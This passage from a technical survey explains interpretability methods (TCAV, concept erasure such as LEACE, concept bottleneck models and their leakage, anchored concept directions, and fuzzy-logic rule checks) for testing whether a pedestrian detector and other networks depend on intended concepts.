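So the same intervention can have a large effect in one place and none in another. If an engineer forced on the arm units for a spot in the middle of an empty road and the detector found no person, it might not respond to arms at all, or it might only not respond to them there.

The most practical result concerned visual glitches. It took about ten minutes to find 20 units, out of 512, whose strongest activations coincided with glitches. Switching them off lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance, a measure of how far generated pictures are from real ones, from 43.16 to 27.14. Switching off 20 random units left it at 43.17. This comparison is worth copying because almost any damage to a network changes its output.

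### TCAV

When a concept is spread over many units, a test has to use a concept vector. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presents the best-known such test, TCAV, which measures whether a small push along the concept vector raises the score of a class.

Let *a* be the layer's activations for an image, *h(a)* the score that the rest of the network computes for the class, and *v* the concept vector scaled to length 1. The sensitivity of the score to the concept is

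*S = lim [h(a + εv) − h(a)] / ε = ∇h(a) · v*

as the step *ε* shrinks to zero. The gradient *∇h(a)* lists how fast the score changes with each activation, so one can calculate *S* without actually moving the activations. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which *S* is positive.

For example, if *v* = (0.6, 0.8), an image with gradient (0.4, −0.2) has *S* = 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08 and counts, while an image with gradient (0.1, −0.5) has *S* = 0.06 − 0.40 = −0.34 and doesn't. If 80 out of 100 pedestrian images count, the score is 0.8.

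Any set of images, even a random one, yields a vector, and a meaningless vector can get a high score by chance. Kim and colleagues therefore fit the vector many times, typically 500, each time with different random images as the examples without the concept. They then use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5. In one network, a result suggesting that dots matter for recognising zebras failed this test.

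They also tested TCAV on networks for which they roughly knew the right answer. They trained four classifiers on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into the image, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much each classifier relied on the picture itself. TCAV scores closely tracked this accuracy. Fifty people judging the same thing from heat maps were right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

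Some results on ordinary networks are useful for finding shortcuts. Arms mattered more than the other concepts tested for recognising a dumbbell, and an earlier visualisation of "dumbbell" had also included an arm holding it. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of more advanced disease had a fairly high score for the mild grade, and the network did often rate mild cases as too severe.

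As evidence for condition 2, however, TCAV has several weaknesses:

- It ignores size. A class whose score rises by a tiny amount on every image gets a perfect 1.
- Passing the t-test doesn't mean that the effect is large. If the scores of 500 runs average 0.52 with a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.0045, and the result is highly significant.
- It covers only an infinitesimal step. Suppose the person score is zero until the evidence passes a threshold. Just below the threshold *S* is zero, although adding a whole arm would make the detector report a person.
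- The vector may point partly towards something else.

The last weakness is the most serious, as the two-number detector shows. If its arm head was fitted on photographs where arms and street lights always appear together, the vector could be about (0.7, 0.7). The detector uses only the street light, so its gradient is (0, 1), and *S* is 0.7 for every image. TCAV would give arms a perfect score even though the detector doesn't use them. Repeating the fit with other random images would not help as long as all the arm examples also contain street lights.

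### Erasing a concept from a layer

One can also remove everything a linear head could use to read the concept, instead of making a tiny push, and then run the rest of the network. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) with BERT, a language model that predicts words. They fitted a linear head for a grammatical property, deleted the directions it used, fitted another head to what was left, and repeated this until a new head did hardly better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions.

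Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly when it could see the word itself. The last two columns show its accuracy after removal.

| Property | Accuracy of head | Directions removed | Property removed | Random directions removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
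| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A head could identify the start of a phrase fairly well (always guessing the more common answer would be right 59% of the time), yet removing this information did not harm BERT's performance. Grammatical relations were the hardest to read, and removing them did the most damage. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how well a head reads a property and how much BERT depends on it, but they tested only six properties.

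The table also shows the method's biggest problem. BERT represents each word with 768 numbers, so removing 738 directions to erase grammatical relations leaves only 30, and removing random directions instead did nearly as much damage. That result is therefore weak evidence, though the one for coarse parts of speech is much stronger. When Elazar and colleagues gave the part-of-speech labels back to the network and retrained its final step, accuracy recovered fully.

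The conclusion also depends on the input. When BERT had to guess a hidden word, as it was trained to do, removing information about where phrases start lowered its accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, slightly more than random removal did. The experiment tests only the part of the network after the removal, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers.

*LEACE* (2023) introduced a way to erase concepts with much less damage. It relies on the fact that if images with and without arms have the same average activations, a linear head's average output is also the same for both groups. Because the usual losses are convex, replacing every output with that average can't increase the expected loss, so no linear head beats a constant guess. The converse also holds, so equal averages are both necessary and sufficient for linear erasure.

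LEACE does this with the smallest possible change, in the sense of mean squared distance:

*r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − μ)*

The formula subtracts the mean activations *μ* and applies *W*, which rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions. Then *P* keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and *W⁺* undoes the rescaling. Finally, the formula subtracts the result from the original activations. For a yes-or-no concept such as "arm", this removes at most one direction, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes.

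To erase part-of-speech information from BERT, LEACE removed 17 directions, while the older method removed 360 and still left some information behind. The erasure had its greatest effect at layer 6 with the older method and at layer 11 with LEACE. This difference must come from the method, so anyone who had used only the older one would probably have misidentified the layer where BERT most uses parts of speech.

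Erasing part-of-speech information at every layer gives clearer evidence that a network uses it. In the language model LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random directions left the error unchanged. But an older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which is worse than predicting from word frequencies alone. So the size of the effect depends heavily on how much other information the method removes along with the concept.

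### Why an erased concept may survive

LEACE only guarantees that *linear* heads can't detect the erased concept, and the rest of the network isn't linear. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for half of all images with arms, −2 for the other half, and 0 for images without arms. The average activation is 0 both with and without arms, so LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer can compute the activation's absolute value, which is 2 for every image with arms and 0 for all others. The detector could therefore depend entirely on arms, and erasing them with LEACE would have no effect. *LEACE* conjectures that no method can block every nonlinear reading of a concept without harming other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arise.

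Deleting the vector of a fitted head is even less thorough. Mikriukov and colleagues found accurate heads for the same concept whose vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.66. Deleting one of two such vectors leaves about three quarters of the other's length, since √(1 − 0.66²) is about 0.75. The deletion might barely affect a detector that uses the other vector.

Retraining can also bring back the effects of an erased concept. *LEACE* removed gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Before the erasure, a classifier fitted to predict people's professions had an average gap of 0.198 between women and men in how often it recognised the right profession. The gap fell to 0.084 after the erasure, then rose to 0.158 when the classifier was refitted to the erased representations. A concept that is unreadable across the whole dataset can still be readable within one class,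 and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* treats erasure within each class as a separate requirement. Engineers who erase "street light" from a detector and then retrain its later layers would have to test the detector again.

### Harmful objects in robot models

The most safety-related check of a single concept comes from *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a defence for models that turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into a robot's movements. The researchers had a language model write roughly 40 instructions for each of 128 concepts, such as "knife" or "bowl", and derived one direction per concept from the resulting activations. While the robot is working, the defence expresses the activations as a weighted sum of these directions. If the total weight on harmful concepts passes a threshold, it reduces the weights of the most harmful ones by 60%.

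To test whether the directions are specific, they weakened one concept at a time. They compared tasks in which the object was dangerous, such as handing a knife to a child, with similar harmless tasks. The table shows the reductions, in percentage points, compared with no defence.

| Concept weakened | Fewer unsafe actions | Fewer successes on harmless tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gasoline | 63.5 | 1.7 |
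| Bleach bottle | 58.9 | 1.3 |
| Knife | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| Scissors | 49.7 | 1.0 |

The first column is good evidence that the robot's actions depend on something in these directions. The second is less impressive than it looks, because the defence does nothing until the total harm score passes the threshold, so it was probably inactive on most harmless tasks. Wen and colleagues also didn't report what happens in the knife tasks if one weakens "scissors" or a random direction instead. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that "knife" is just one of several directions that all stand for danger.

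The directions may not represent the objects, either. Each is the direction in which the activations for a concept's instructions vary most, which may not be the direction that distinguishes knives, for example, from everything else.

The full defence, which weakens up to eight concepts, also worked less well when its directions came from a different benchmark than the one it was tested on. It reduced the rate of successful attacks on one model from 73.4% to 10.9% with directions from the same benchmark, but only to 27.6% with directions from another. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, report a similar problem in language models, where interventions on harmful concepts failed against unfamiliar types of attack.

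### Condition 2 for the arm head

If removing the arm direction makes a detector miss pedestrians, and removing random directions of the same size doesn't, the detector's decisions on those images depend on something the direction carries. This is much stronger evidence than a head's score. It doesn't show that the direction represents arms specifically, which falls under condition 1, because removing a direction that mixes arms and torsos would give the same result.

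The choice of images matters as much as the method. In a photograph of a whole pedestrian, the detector can probably rely on the head and torso, so removing the "arm" concept may change nothing even if the detector uses arms when the rest of the body is hidden. To test the requirement, the engineer should remove the concept on images where the detector finds a person who is hidden except for an arm. She should report those results separately, since such images are rare and an average over all pedestrians would hide them, just as overall accuracy hid the youth hostels. As a further check, she could remove "wheel" or "street light" on the same images.

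A negative result is harder to interpret. The detector may get the same information by a second route, encode it nonlinearly, or have used it in an earlier layer. Removing several directions at several layers makes these explanations less likely, but it also does more damage and may produce activations unlike any that occurred in training. The value that replaces a unit's activation also matters. Morcos and colleagues did more damage by setting units to their average than by setting them to zero.

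## Networks trained to compute chosen concepts

If removing the arm concept from a trained detector doesn't change its bounding boxes, an engineer can't tell whether the detector ignores arms or gets the same information another way. Developers can avoid some of this uncertainty by deciding, during training, where the network will compute a concept and what its answer may depend on. They can add a concept head as an extra output, force the whole answer through the concepts, or reserve a direction in a layer for a concept, and these designs provide very different guarantees.

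### A concept head as an extra output

The simplest trained-in head branches off from one of the network's layers. Training then minimises two losses together:

*L = L_task + λ · L_concept*

The concept loss, weighted by *λ* in the total loss, pushes the layers below the branch to make arms easy to read from their output. But a different branch produces the detector's boxes, and nothing makes it use the information the arm head uses. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) notes that editing the output of such a head does not change the network's answer. Testing whether the detector depends on arms still requires the removal experiments.

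### Forcing the answer through the concepts

A concept bottleneck model leaves only one route. One network, *g*, turns the image *x* into a list of concept values, and a second one, *f*, computes the answer from that list alone:

*ĉ = g(x)*

*ŷ = f(ĉ)*

To build one, developers can take an ordinary network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a loss that ties each unit to its concept. The second network can be very small, which helps anyone who later wants to prove rules about it. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the pair, where *c* stands for the annotators' concept values and *y* for the correct answer:

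- Independent training fits *g* to minimise *L_concept(g(x), c)* and fits *f* to minimise *L_task(f(c), y)*, so *f* sees only the annotators' values.
- Sequential training fits *g* in the same way, freezes it, and then fits *f* to its outputs by minimising *L_task(f(g(x)), y)*.
- Joint training fits both at once by minimising *L_task(f(g(x)), y) + λ · L_concept(g(x), c)*.

In one task, the network grades arthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3 by first computing ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space. In the other, it identifies 200 species of bird by first computing 112 concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape. The table shows the networks' errors on new images.

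| Network | Typical error in x-ray grade | Birds misidentified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Concepts as extra outputs | 0.425 | 16.2% |
| Bottleneck, independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Bottleneck, joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck networks performed as well as the standard network, and the sequential version did so with a quarter of the training data. On birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by two to seven percentage points. The bottlenecks predicted concepts more accurately than linear heads fitted afterwards to the standard network, with an error rate of 3% on the bird concepts compared with 9% for the linear heads.

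Koh and colleagues also pasted the birds onto new backgrounds. Each species always had the same kind of background during training, and the backgrounds were shuffled for the test. The standard network then misidentified 63% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so it appeared against many backgrounds during training and the network was less likely to associate it with one. This is encouraging for the street-light problem, but the bottleneck still misidentified nearly half the birds, so it has not solved the problem.

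How much accuracy a concept bottleneck loses depends on whether its concepts contain enough information for the task. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) reports that an ordinary network reached 94% accuracy at adding handwritten digits, while a concept bottleneck reached 23% because its training concepts left out facts such as "the first digit is 5". On images of animals, the two networks reached 98% and 97%. A pedestrian detector would need a richer list of concepts than any of these tasks, because yes-or-no answers about arms and legs don't specify where to draw a box around a person.

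### Correcting concepts by hand

The main attraction of a bottleneck is that a person can correct the concepts it predicts. If a radiologist sees that a predicted bone spur is actually a flaw in the x-ray, she can set that concept to its true value, and *f* computes a new grade.

Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with the annotators' values. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the error in x-ray grades from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Bird identification also improved substantially, but only after several groups of concepts were corrected. Independent bottlenecks improved the most because their *f* had been trained on true values.

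The bird result is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers gave every bird of a species the same concept values, by majority vote. Someone who knows all the true values therefore almost knows the species. An Alignment Forum post, *Universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck*, calls the link between concept and class in this dataset trivial and finds the improvement unsurprising. Hill and colleagues also found that correcting some of the concepts their networks had discovered made no difference or lowered accuracy.

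A car in traffic has no expert on board to correct its concepts, but a safety engineer can use them to run a cleaner experiment. She can set "arm" to zero, run *f* again and see whether the network still detects the person, without worrying that the information reaches the answer by another route. This works only if the number in the "arm" unit stands for arms and nothing else. A result from one of the x-ray networks suggests that it might not. Koh and colleagues had trained that network jointly with a low weight on the concept loss, and its error rose slightly when they gave it the true concepts.

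### Answers carried in the decimals

In most bottlenecks, *g* passes on numbers between 0 and 1 instead of a plain yes or no. These soft values can carry much more than the concept. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe an animal classifier whose only two concepts are "fur" and "tail". Cats and dogs have both, so the concepts cannot tell them apart. But suppose joint training leads *g* to give cats a slightly higher value for fur and dogs a slightly higher value for tail, and *f* computes

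*probability of cat = σ(50 · (fur − tail))*

With invented numbers, this happens:

| Photograph | Fur | Tail | Probability of cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cat | 0.62 | 0.51 | 99.6% |
| Dog | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.4% |
| Dog, after an expert sets fur to 1 | 1 | 0.62 | over 99.9% |
| Dog, after an expert sets both to 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Every concept value in the table is correct when rounded to yes or no, but the classifier works only because the decimals carry extra information, which researchers call leakage. If an expert confirms that the dog has fur, the classifier changes its answer to cat. Leakage doesn't require values near 0.5, because 0.99 and 0.98 would carry the same information if *f* multiplied the difference by 550. High concept accuracy therefore doesn't prevent leakage. In a pedestrian detector, the decimals of "arm" could encode whether a street light is nearby, and a check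 that rounds them would miss it.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, showed how much a joint bottleneck can leak. They trained x-ray graders with one concept instead of ten. These are the errors for the tenth concept, and for all ten together:

| | One concept | All ten concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annotators' concept values | 0.80 | 0.16 |
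| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The joint network predicted the grade almost as well with a single concept's number as with ten, and far better than is possible from that concept's true value alone. It must have used the number to pass on its estimate of the grade.

Training *g* without reference to the task does not necessarily prevent leakage, as Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They trained *g* to recognise the digits 4 and 5 in a set of handwritten digits that contained neither. The correct value for both concepts was therefore always "no", which gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. But when they froze *g* and trained *f* on its outputs, *f* told odd from even with 69% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. The value *g* gave for "4" was always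 low, but it varied with how much a digit looked like a 4, and this variation helped *f* tell odd from even.

In another of their experiments, the answer is yes if at least two of three independent concepts are present, but the bottleneck contains only two of them. Those two determine the answer when they agree, but half the time they differ and the answer depends on the missing concept. The best possible AUC from the two true values is therefore 0.875. A joint bottleneck reached 0.999, and each of its two concept values also predicted the missing concept, with an AUC of about 0.75. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept did not help, because the unit did not reliably learn to represent it.

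### Measuring leakage

Leakage has a fairly simple definition in information theory. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says a concept output *ĉ* leaks information about the answer *y* if

*I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)*

where *I* is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about the other. If half the photographs show cats, the true value of "fur" reveals 0 bits about the species, while the leaking value of 0.62 or 0.51 reveals 1 bit.

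Estimating these quantities for real networks is harder. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that follows the expected trends on artificial data, but its stability depends on which classifier is used for the estimate. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) makes a more direct comparison by training one simple classifier on the true concepts and another on the predicted ones, for growing subsets of concepts, and recording how much better the classifier trained on predicted concepts does.

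A low leakage score can be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs, each trained once. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage of 0.052, and a design that represents each concept by a whole vector had 0.098. A design that predicts the answer directly from the image had the lowest score, 0.002. Its concepts carry no extra information because the answer doesn't come from them, so on condition 2 the design is no better than an extra output.

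*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage by shuffling the concept labels among the training images and retraining the network. The shuffled labels contain no information about the image or its class, so any accuracy above guessing has to come from leakage. The paper's own model passed, but a "label-free" bottleneck, whose concepts do not come from human annotators, leaked strongly. An engineer could run the same test on a pedestrian detector with one more training run.

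Designs that give each concept a vector deserve particular suspicion. Hill and colleagues compared a bottleneck that has one number per concept with one that uses vectors, on a task of adding digits. Both predicted the given concepts with an AUC of 0.99, but accuracy on the sums was 23% with single numbers and 92% with vectors. Most of that difference presumably comes from information in the vectors beyond the concepts. Developers adopted vectors for their accuracy, but *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) likewise warns that they may make a network less interpretable than an ordinary bottleneck would.

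### Rounding the values and adding a side channel

The most direct remedy is for *g* to pass *f* only a yes or no for each concept. Havasi and colleagues also train *g* and *f* separately on the annotators' values. The separate training matters as much as the rounding, because *f* can't learn a code in the outputs of *g* if it never sees them during training. Rounding alone still leaves room for a code, since ten yes-or-no values can form 1,024 patterns, enough to encode a good deal. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts with yes-or-no values captured more about the data than one might expect.

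Hard values usually lower accuracy, and Havasi and colleagues trace this to two causes. First, *g* predicts each concept separately, so it may give some probability to an animal with both fur and scales. They let it predict the concepts one after another, each in light of the previous ones. Second, the concepts may be incomplete. For this they add a side channel, a few extra yes-or-no values without names that *g* learns freely, and they measure how much the network needs it:

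*completeness = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)*

If the concepts provide 1.5 bits of information about the answer, and the concepts and image together provide 2, completeness is 0.75. With both changes, hard bottlenecks were as accurate as leaking ones and responded much better to corrections.

Whether a side channel is acceptable depends on the purpose. Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) object that it brings leakage back, and Koh and colleagues had already noted that one cannot cleanly change a single concept if the side channel may carry it too. For condition 2 this objection seems decisive. If setting "arm" to zero leaves the person box in place, the unnamed values may have carried the information about the arm. Havasi and colleagues' network can also compute answers without the side channel, by averaging over its likely values, and a safety argument about the concepts could cover only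 those answers.

### Right answers with the wrong meanings

Suppose a bottleneck has hard values and no side channel. The "arm" value could still respond to something other than arms.

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect an output, to check whether networks predict each concept from the relevant part of the image. For "wing pattern", the maps covered the entire bird, and for "leg colour" they missed the leg. This happened with both independent and joint bottlenecks. The researchers caution that saliency maps may not suit this purpose, so the result suggests a problem but doesn't prove it. The way the birds were labelled is another reason to expect this problem. If every crow is labelled "black legs", a network can recognise a crow by its head and infer the colour of its legs.

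The problem is worse when developers have labels only for the final answer and rely on a known rule to give the concepts their meaning. Suppose a network has two concept values, "arm" and "leg", and a fixed rule that a person is present if either is. Training on person labels alone could produce a network whose "arm" value responds to legs and whose "leg" value responds to arms, yet every answer would be right. The answers would also be right if "arm" responded to any part of a person and "leg" were always zero. Researchers call such solutions reasoning shortcuts. If a rule treats five concepts alike, there are 120 ways to assign the five names, all with identical answers, so testing the answers could not reveal a mix-up. It would surface only when somebody used a concept for another purpose, such as recognising a raised arm as a signal to stop.

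Labelling the concepts keeps the network from simply swapping two of them, but its "arm" value can still respond to torsos if arms and torsos always appear together in the training images. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that such a network can have high concept accuracy on a skewed set of validation images.

Two designs from 2026 try to let people inspect what a concept responds to. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) first uses a segmentation model to cut the image into parts and masks out the rest. The network matches each part to the most similar of a set of learned prototypes, which are pieces of training images, and copies that prototype's yes-or-no concept values. A person can look through the prototypes and relabel or delete any that are wrong, such as a lamp post labelled "arm". Accuracy stayed close to that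 of other concept bottleneck models.

This improves on a single unexplained number because the masked pixels cannot have influenced the concept. But a neural network still determines which prototype a new part resembles, and the inspector sees only the prototype, not how the network made the comparison. The design also depends on the segmentation model to find the arm behind the van.

In *Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) build the bottleneck on the internal code of an image generator. To locate a concept in an image, they shift the code along the concept's direction by increasing amounts, generate the altered images and mark the pixels that keep changing. On skin images and chest x-rays, the marked regions look tighter than those of earlier methods. But they compared the regions only by eye, even though the skin dataset includes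 annotated regions they could have used to score overlap. The model also predicted the concepts poorly, with average F1 scores of 63% on skin images and 39% on x-rays, so a well-placed mark often belongs to a wrongly predicted concept.

### Reserving a direction for a concept

Some developers fix only where the network represents a few concepts, rather than making it compute the whole answer from a list of them. Concept whitening, a method from 2020, removes the correlations between the units of a layer and rotates the layer so that examples of a concept score highest along one chosen axis. Bau and colleagues found that ordinary training also aligns concepts with individual axes to some extent, even though it isn't designed to.

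Removing correlations is not enough to separate concepts. If *a* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and *b* = *a*², their correlation is zero, yet *a* determines *b*. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a whitened network to decide whether a digit is less than 4, with axes for "1" and "2". The axes met the method's criteria for purity, but the researchers could still predict "1", "2" and "3" from either axis. One reason is that the criteria summarise each axis by one number per image, while the rest of the network receives the whole activation map.

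Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, need far fewer labels. Their training loss has three parts:

*L = L_task + λ₁ · L_separation + λ₂ · (1 − z · v)*

Here *z* is the layer's activation vector, scaled to length 1, and *v* is the direction reserved for the concept. The separation term keeps the vectors of different inputs apart. The last term applies only to labelled examples and is zero when their vectors point exactly along *v*.

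They tested this on a toy network that compresses a colour into four numbers and reconstructs it. About 83 labelled examples of "red", out of 96,064, were enough to place red on the first axis. When they removed that component from the activations, the error for red rose by 0.284, and lime and purple stayed intact. An error of 0.25 is what one would get if red came out as middle grey, so little of the red survived. (These figures come from one of the most selective of 60 trained networks, but the others behaved similarly.)

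Permanently deleting the axis by setting its weights to zero was less selective. The error rose by 0.333 for red and 0.341 for cyan, because nothing had stopped the network from also using the axis for cyan. Fraser and Wielopolski solved this by pushing all colours, including red, off the axis early in training, and only later drawing red onto it. In the follow-up post *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* (2026), they report that deletion then removed red without measurable damage elsewhere.

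Training a network to pull labeled examples toward a direction does not reserve that direction for the labeled concept. A pedestrian detector with an anchored "arm" axis could also use that axis for branches, and could store a second copy of the arm information elsewhere. The follow-up post describes a similar open question for language models, which is whether later blocks might bypass the anchored concept.

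### Language models

In text, researchers rarely have concept labels, and recent designs mostly do without them. In *Concept Layers*, Bidusa and Markovitch (2025) insert a step into a trained language model. They choose 100 concepts from Wikipedia's categories and use the model's activations for each concept's text as that concept's direction. The new step scores the activations against these directions, then rebuilds them from the scores alone. A short training phase adapts the later layers to the loss of detail.

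In *Gated Concept Adapters*, Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) attach small readouts to several layers of a model without changing the flow through it. The final classifier receives only the readouts' outputs. The readouts are trained on the task, with extra losses that discourage duplicates, and other language models suggest names for them afterwards. Ranjbar and colleagues also tested CB-LLM, an earlier concept bottleneck language model that uses concepts generated by another model. The table compares each design with a similar model without concepts.

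| Design | Task | Without concepts | With concepts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CB-LLM | News topics, accuracy | 94.8% | 94.5% |
| Concept Layers | News topics, accuracy | 91.6% | 91.8% |
| Gated Concept Adapters | News topics, accuracy | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Gated Concept Adapters | Toxic comments, F1 | 0.716 | 0.708 |
| Gated Concept Adapters | 28 emotions, F1 | 0.523 | 0.459 |
| Gated Concept Adapters | Missing verb, accuracy | 52.7% | 50.8% |

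Performance drops slightly on coarse topics and more on fine distinctions. On emotions, starting from a model already trained for the task recovered most of the lost performance, giving an F1 of 0.509.

A Concept Layer can be accurate even if its concepts don't mean what their names suggest. The layer replaces the activations *a* with *M⁺Ma*, where the rows of the matrix *M* are the concept directions. This keeps only the part of *a* that lies in the space spanned by those directions. Any 100 independent directions in that space would give the same result, whatever their names. The names matter only when a user turns a concept up or down, for example by weakening "politics" in a credit decision, and Bidusa and Markovitch offer only a short proof of concept for this.

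Ranjbar and colleagues tested interventions more thoroughly. For toxic comments, removing the ten readouts that most supported the correct answer lowered its probability by 0.347, while removing ten random ones lowered it by 0.003. This confirms that the classifier uses the readouts, but some gap was inevitable because they chose the ten by their contribution. Only about 22 readouts were noticeably active on a typical comment, so a random choice mostly picked inactive ones. For emotions, a control trained without any of the concept losses had an even larger gap. As Ranjbar and colleagues say, the gap measures how much the classifier relies on the readouts, not what the readouts mean.

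More usefully, reweighting the finished toxicity model's readouts changed its behaviour. Ideally, a comment's toxicity score shouldn't change when someone replaces the identity group it mentions. The reweighting cut the average change from 0.448 to 0.236 and lowered F1 by about 0.01. It did not rely on any of the readouts' names.

### What each design guarantees

| Design | Condition 1: the concept is read correctly | Condition 2: the decision depends on it |
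| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra output | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed |
| Bottleneck with soft values, trained jointly or sequentially | Not guaranteed, and good concept accuracy can hide leakage | Appears guaranteed, but the decision may depend on the decimals |
| Bottleneck with yes-or-no values, both parts trained separately | Not guaranteed | The decision depends only on the listed values, and their influence can be calculated |
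| Bottleneck with a side channel | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed unless the side channel is off |
| Reserved direction | Not guaranteed | Not guaranteed, since copies may exist elsewhere |
| Readouts named after training | Not guaranteed | The decision depends on the readouts, but perhaps not on what their names describe |

No design guarantees condition 1 by itself, because in every case a network learns from examples how to get from pixels to the concept. An arm value in a strict bottleneck therefore has to be tested on the same images as a post-hoc head.

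The strict bottleneck settles part of condition 2. Even with it, *f* may give "arm" no weight, but an engineer can check this by changing the value of "arm" and recomputing the answer, which is far easier than interpreting an ablation. However, she needs a new network and concept labels for the whole training set, and the new network will probably miss more pedestrians wherever the list of concepts is incomplete.

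## Checking logical rules over concept outputs

Once heads or a bottleneck supply numbers for "arm" and "leg", the engineer can write "limbs usually belong to a person" as a formula that a computer can evaluate on any image. She then wants to know whether the detector also satisfies the rule on untested images (condition 3) and whether satisfying it makes the car safer (condition 4).

### From a sentence to a truth value

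Schwalbe and colleagues wrote the requirement as a formula for each pixel:

*(eye OR arm OR wrist OR leg OR ankle) → person*

Five post-hoc heads provide the values on the left. The value on the right comes from the detector's boxes. Each pixel inside a person box gets the box's confidence score, and every other pixel gets 0.

Fuzzy logic keeps values between 0 and 1 and defines AND, OR and "implies" as arithmetic on them. Ordinary logic would require rounding each value to true or false, so 0.51 would count the same as 0.99. Schwalbe and colleagues read "a implies b" as "not a, or b" and used three standard versions of fuzzy logic, which all agree with ordinary logic when every value is exactly 0 or 1. The last column shows the truth of "arm implies person" at a pixel where the arm head outputs 0.8 and the person value is 0.1.

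| Logic | a AND b | a OR b | a implies b | Arm 0.8, person 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Łukasiewicz | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(1, a + b) | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 0.30 |
| Product | a · b | a + b − a · b | 1 − a + a · b | 0.28 |
| Gödel | min(a, b) | max(a, b) | max(1 − a, b) | 0.20 |

Subtracting the truth value from 1 gives an alarm value, here between 0.70 and 0.80. A monitor in the car can calculate this value for every camera image with little extra computation and sound an alarm when the value passes a threshold.

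The choice of formula matters most where all values are small. Logicians have an alternative to "not a, or b" as the definition of "implies", which in product logic is b / a, capped at 1. For a patch of sky with an arm value (a) of 0.02 and a person value (b) of 0.001, the alternative gives 0.05, so the rule looks badly broken even though the patch contains no arm or person. "Not a, or b" gives 0.98. Schwalbe and colleagues got many false alarms with the alternative definition and dropped it.

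The OR on the left has a similar effect. If all five heads output 0.1, the combined value is 0.1 in Gödel logic, 0.41 in product logic and 0.5 in Łukasiewicz logic.

### Why the heads need calibration

These sums make sense only if a given score means roughly the same for every head. The arm head is calibrated if about 80% of the pixels it scores at 0.8 belong to an arm, and likewise for other scores. If a 0.8 from the eye head is right 30% of the time and a 0.8 from the arm head is right 95% of the time, the formula gives weak and strong evidence the same weight.

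The usual losses for fitting heads work against this. The weighted cross-entropy from *Net2Vec* counts an arm pixel 49 times as much as any other pixel if arms fill 2% of the image. For a pixel whose true chance of being an arm is *p*, the output with the lowest expected loss is

*s = 0.98p / (0.98p + 0.02(1 − p))*

At *p* = 0.02 this is exactly 0.5, so the head reports an even chance where the true chance is one in fifty.

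Schwalbe and colleagues compared losses on Mask R-CNN by sorting the outputs into groups and measuring the largest gap between a group's average output and the share of its pixels that were correct. Averaged over the five concepts, the gap was 0.88 for weighted cross-entropy, 0.62 for Dice and 0.15 for plain cross-entropy. They therefore dropped the Dice loss, which Schwalbe had introduced a year earlier because it located body parts better. At a cut-off of 0.5, plain cross-entropy gave a lower mean set IoU than Dice (0.22 against 0.26), but with the cut-off tuned to about 0.23 it gave a higher one (0.30 against 0.27).

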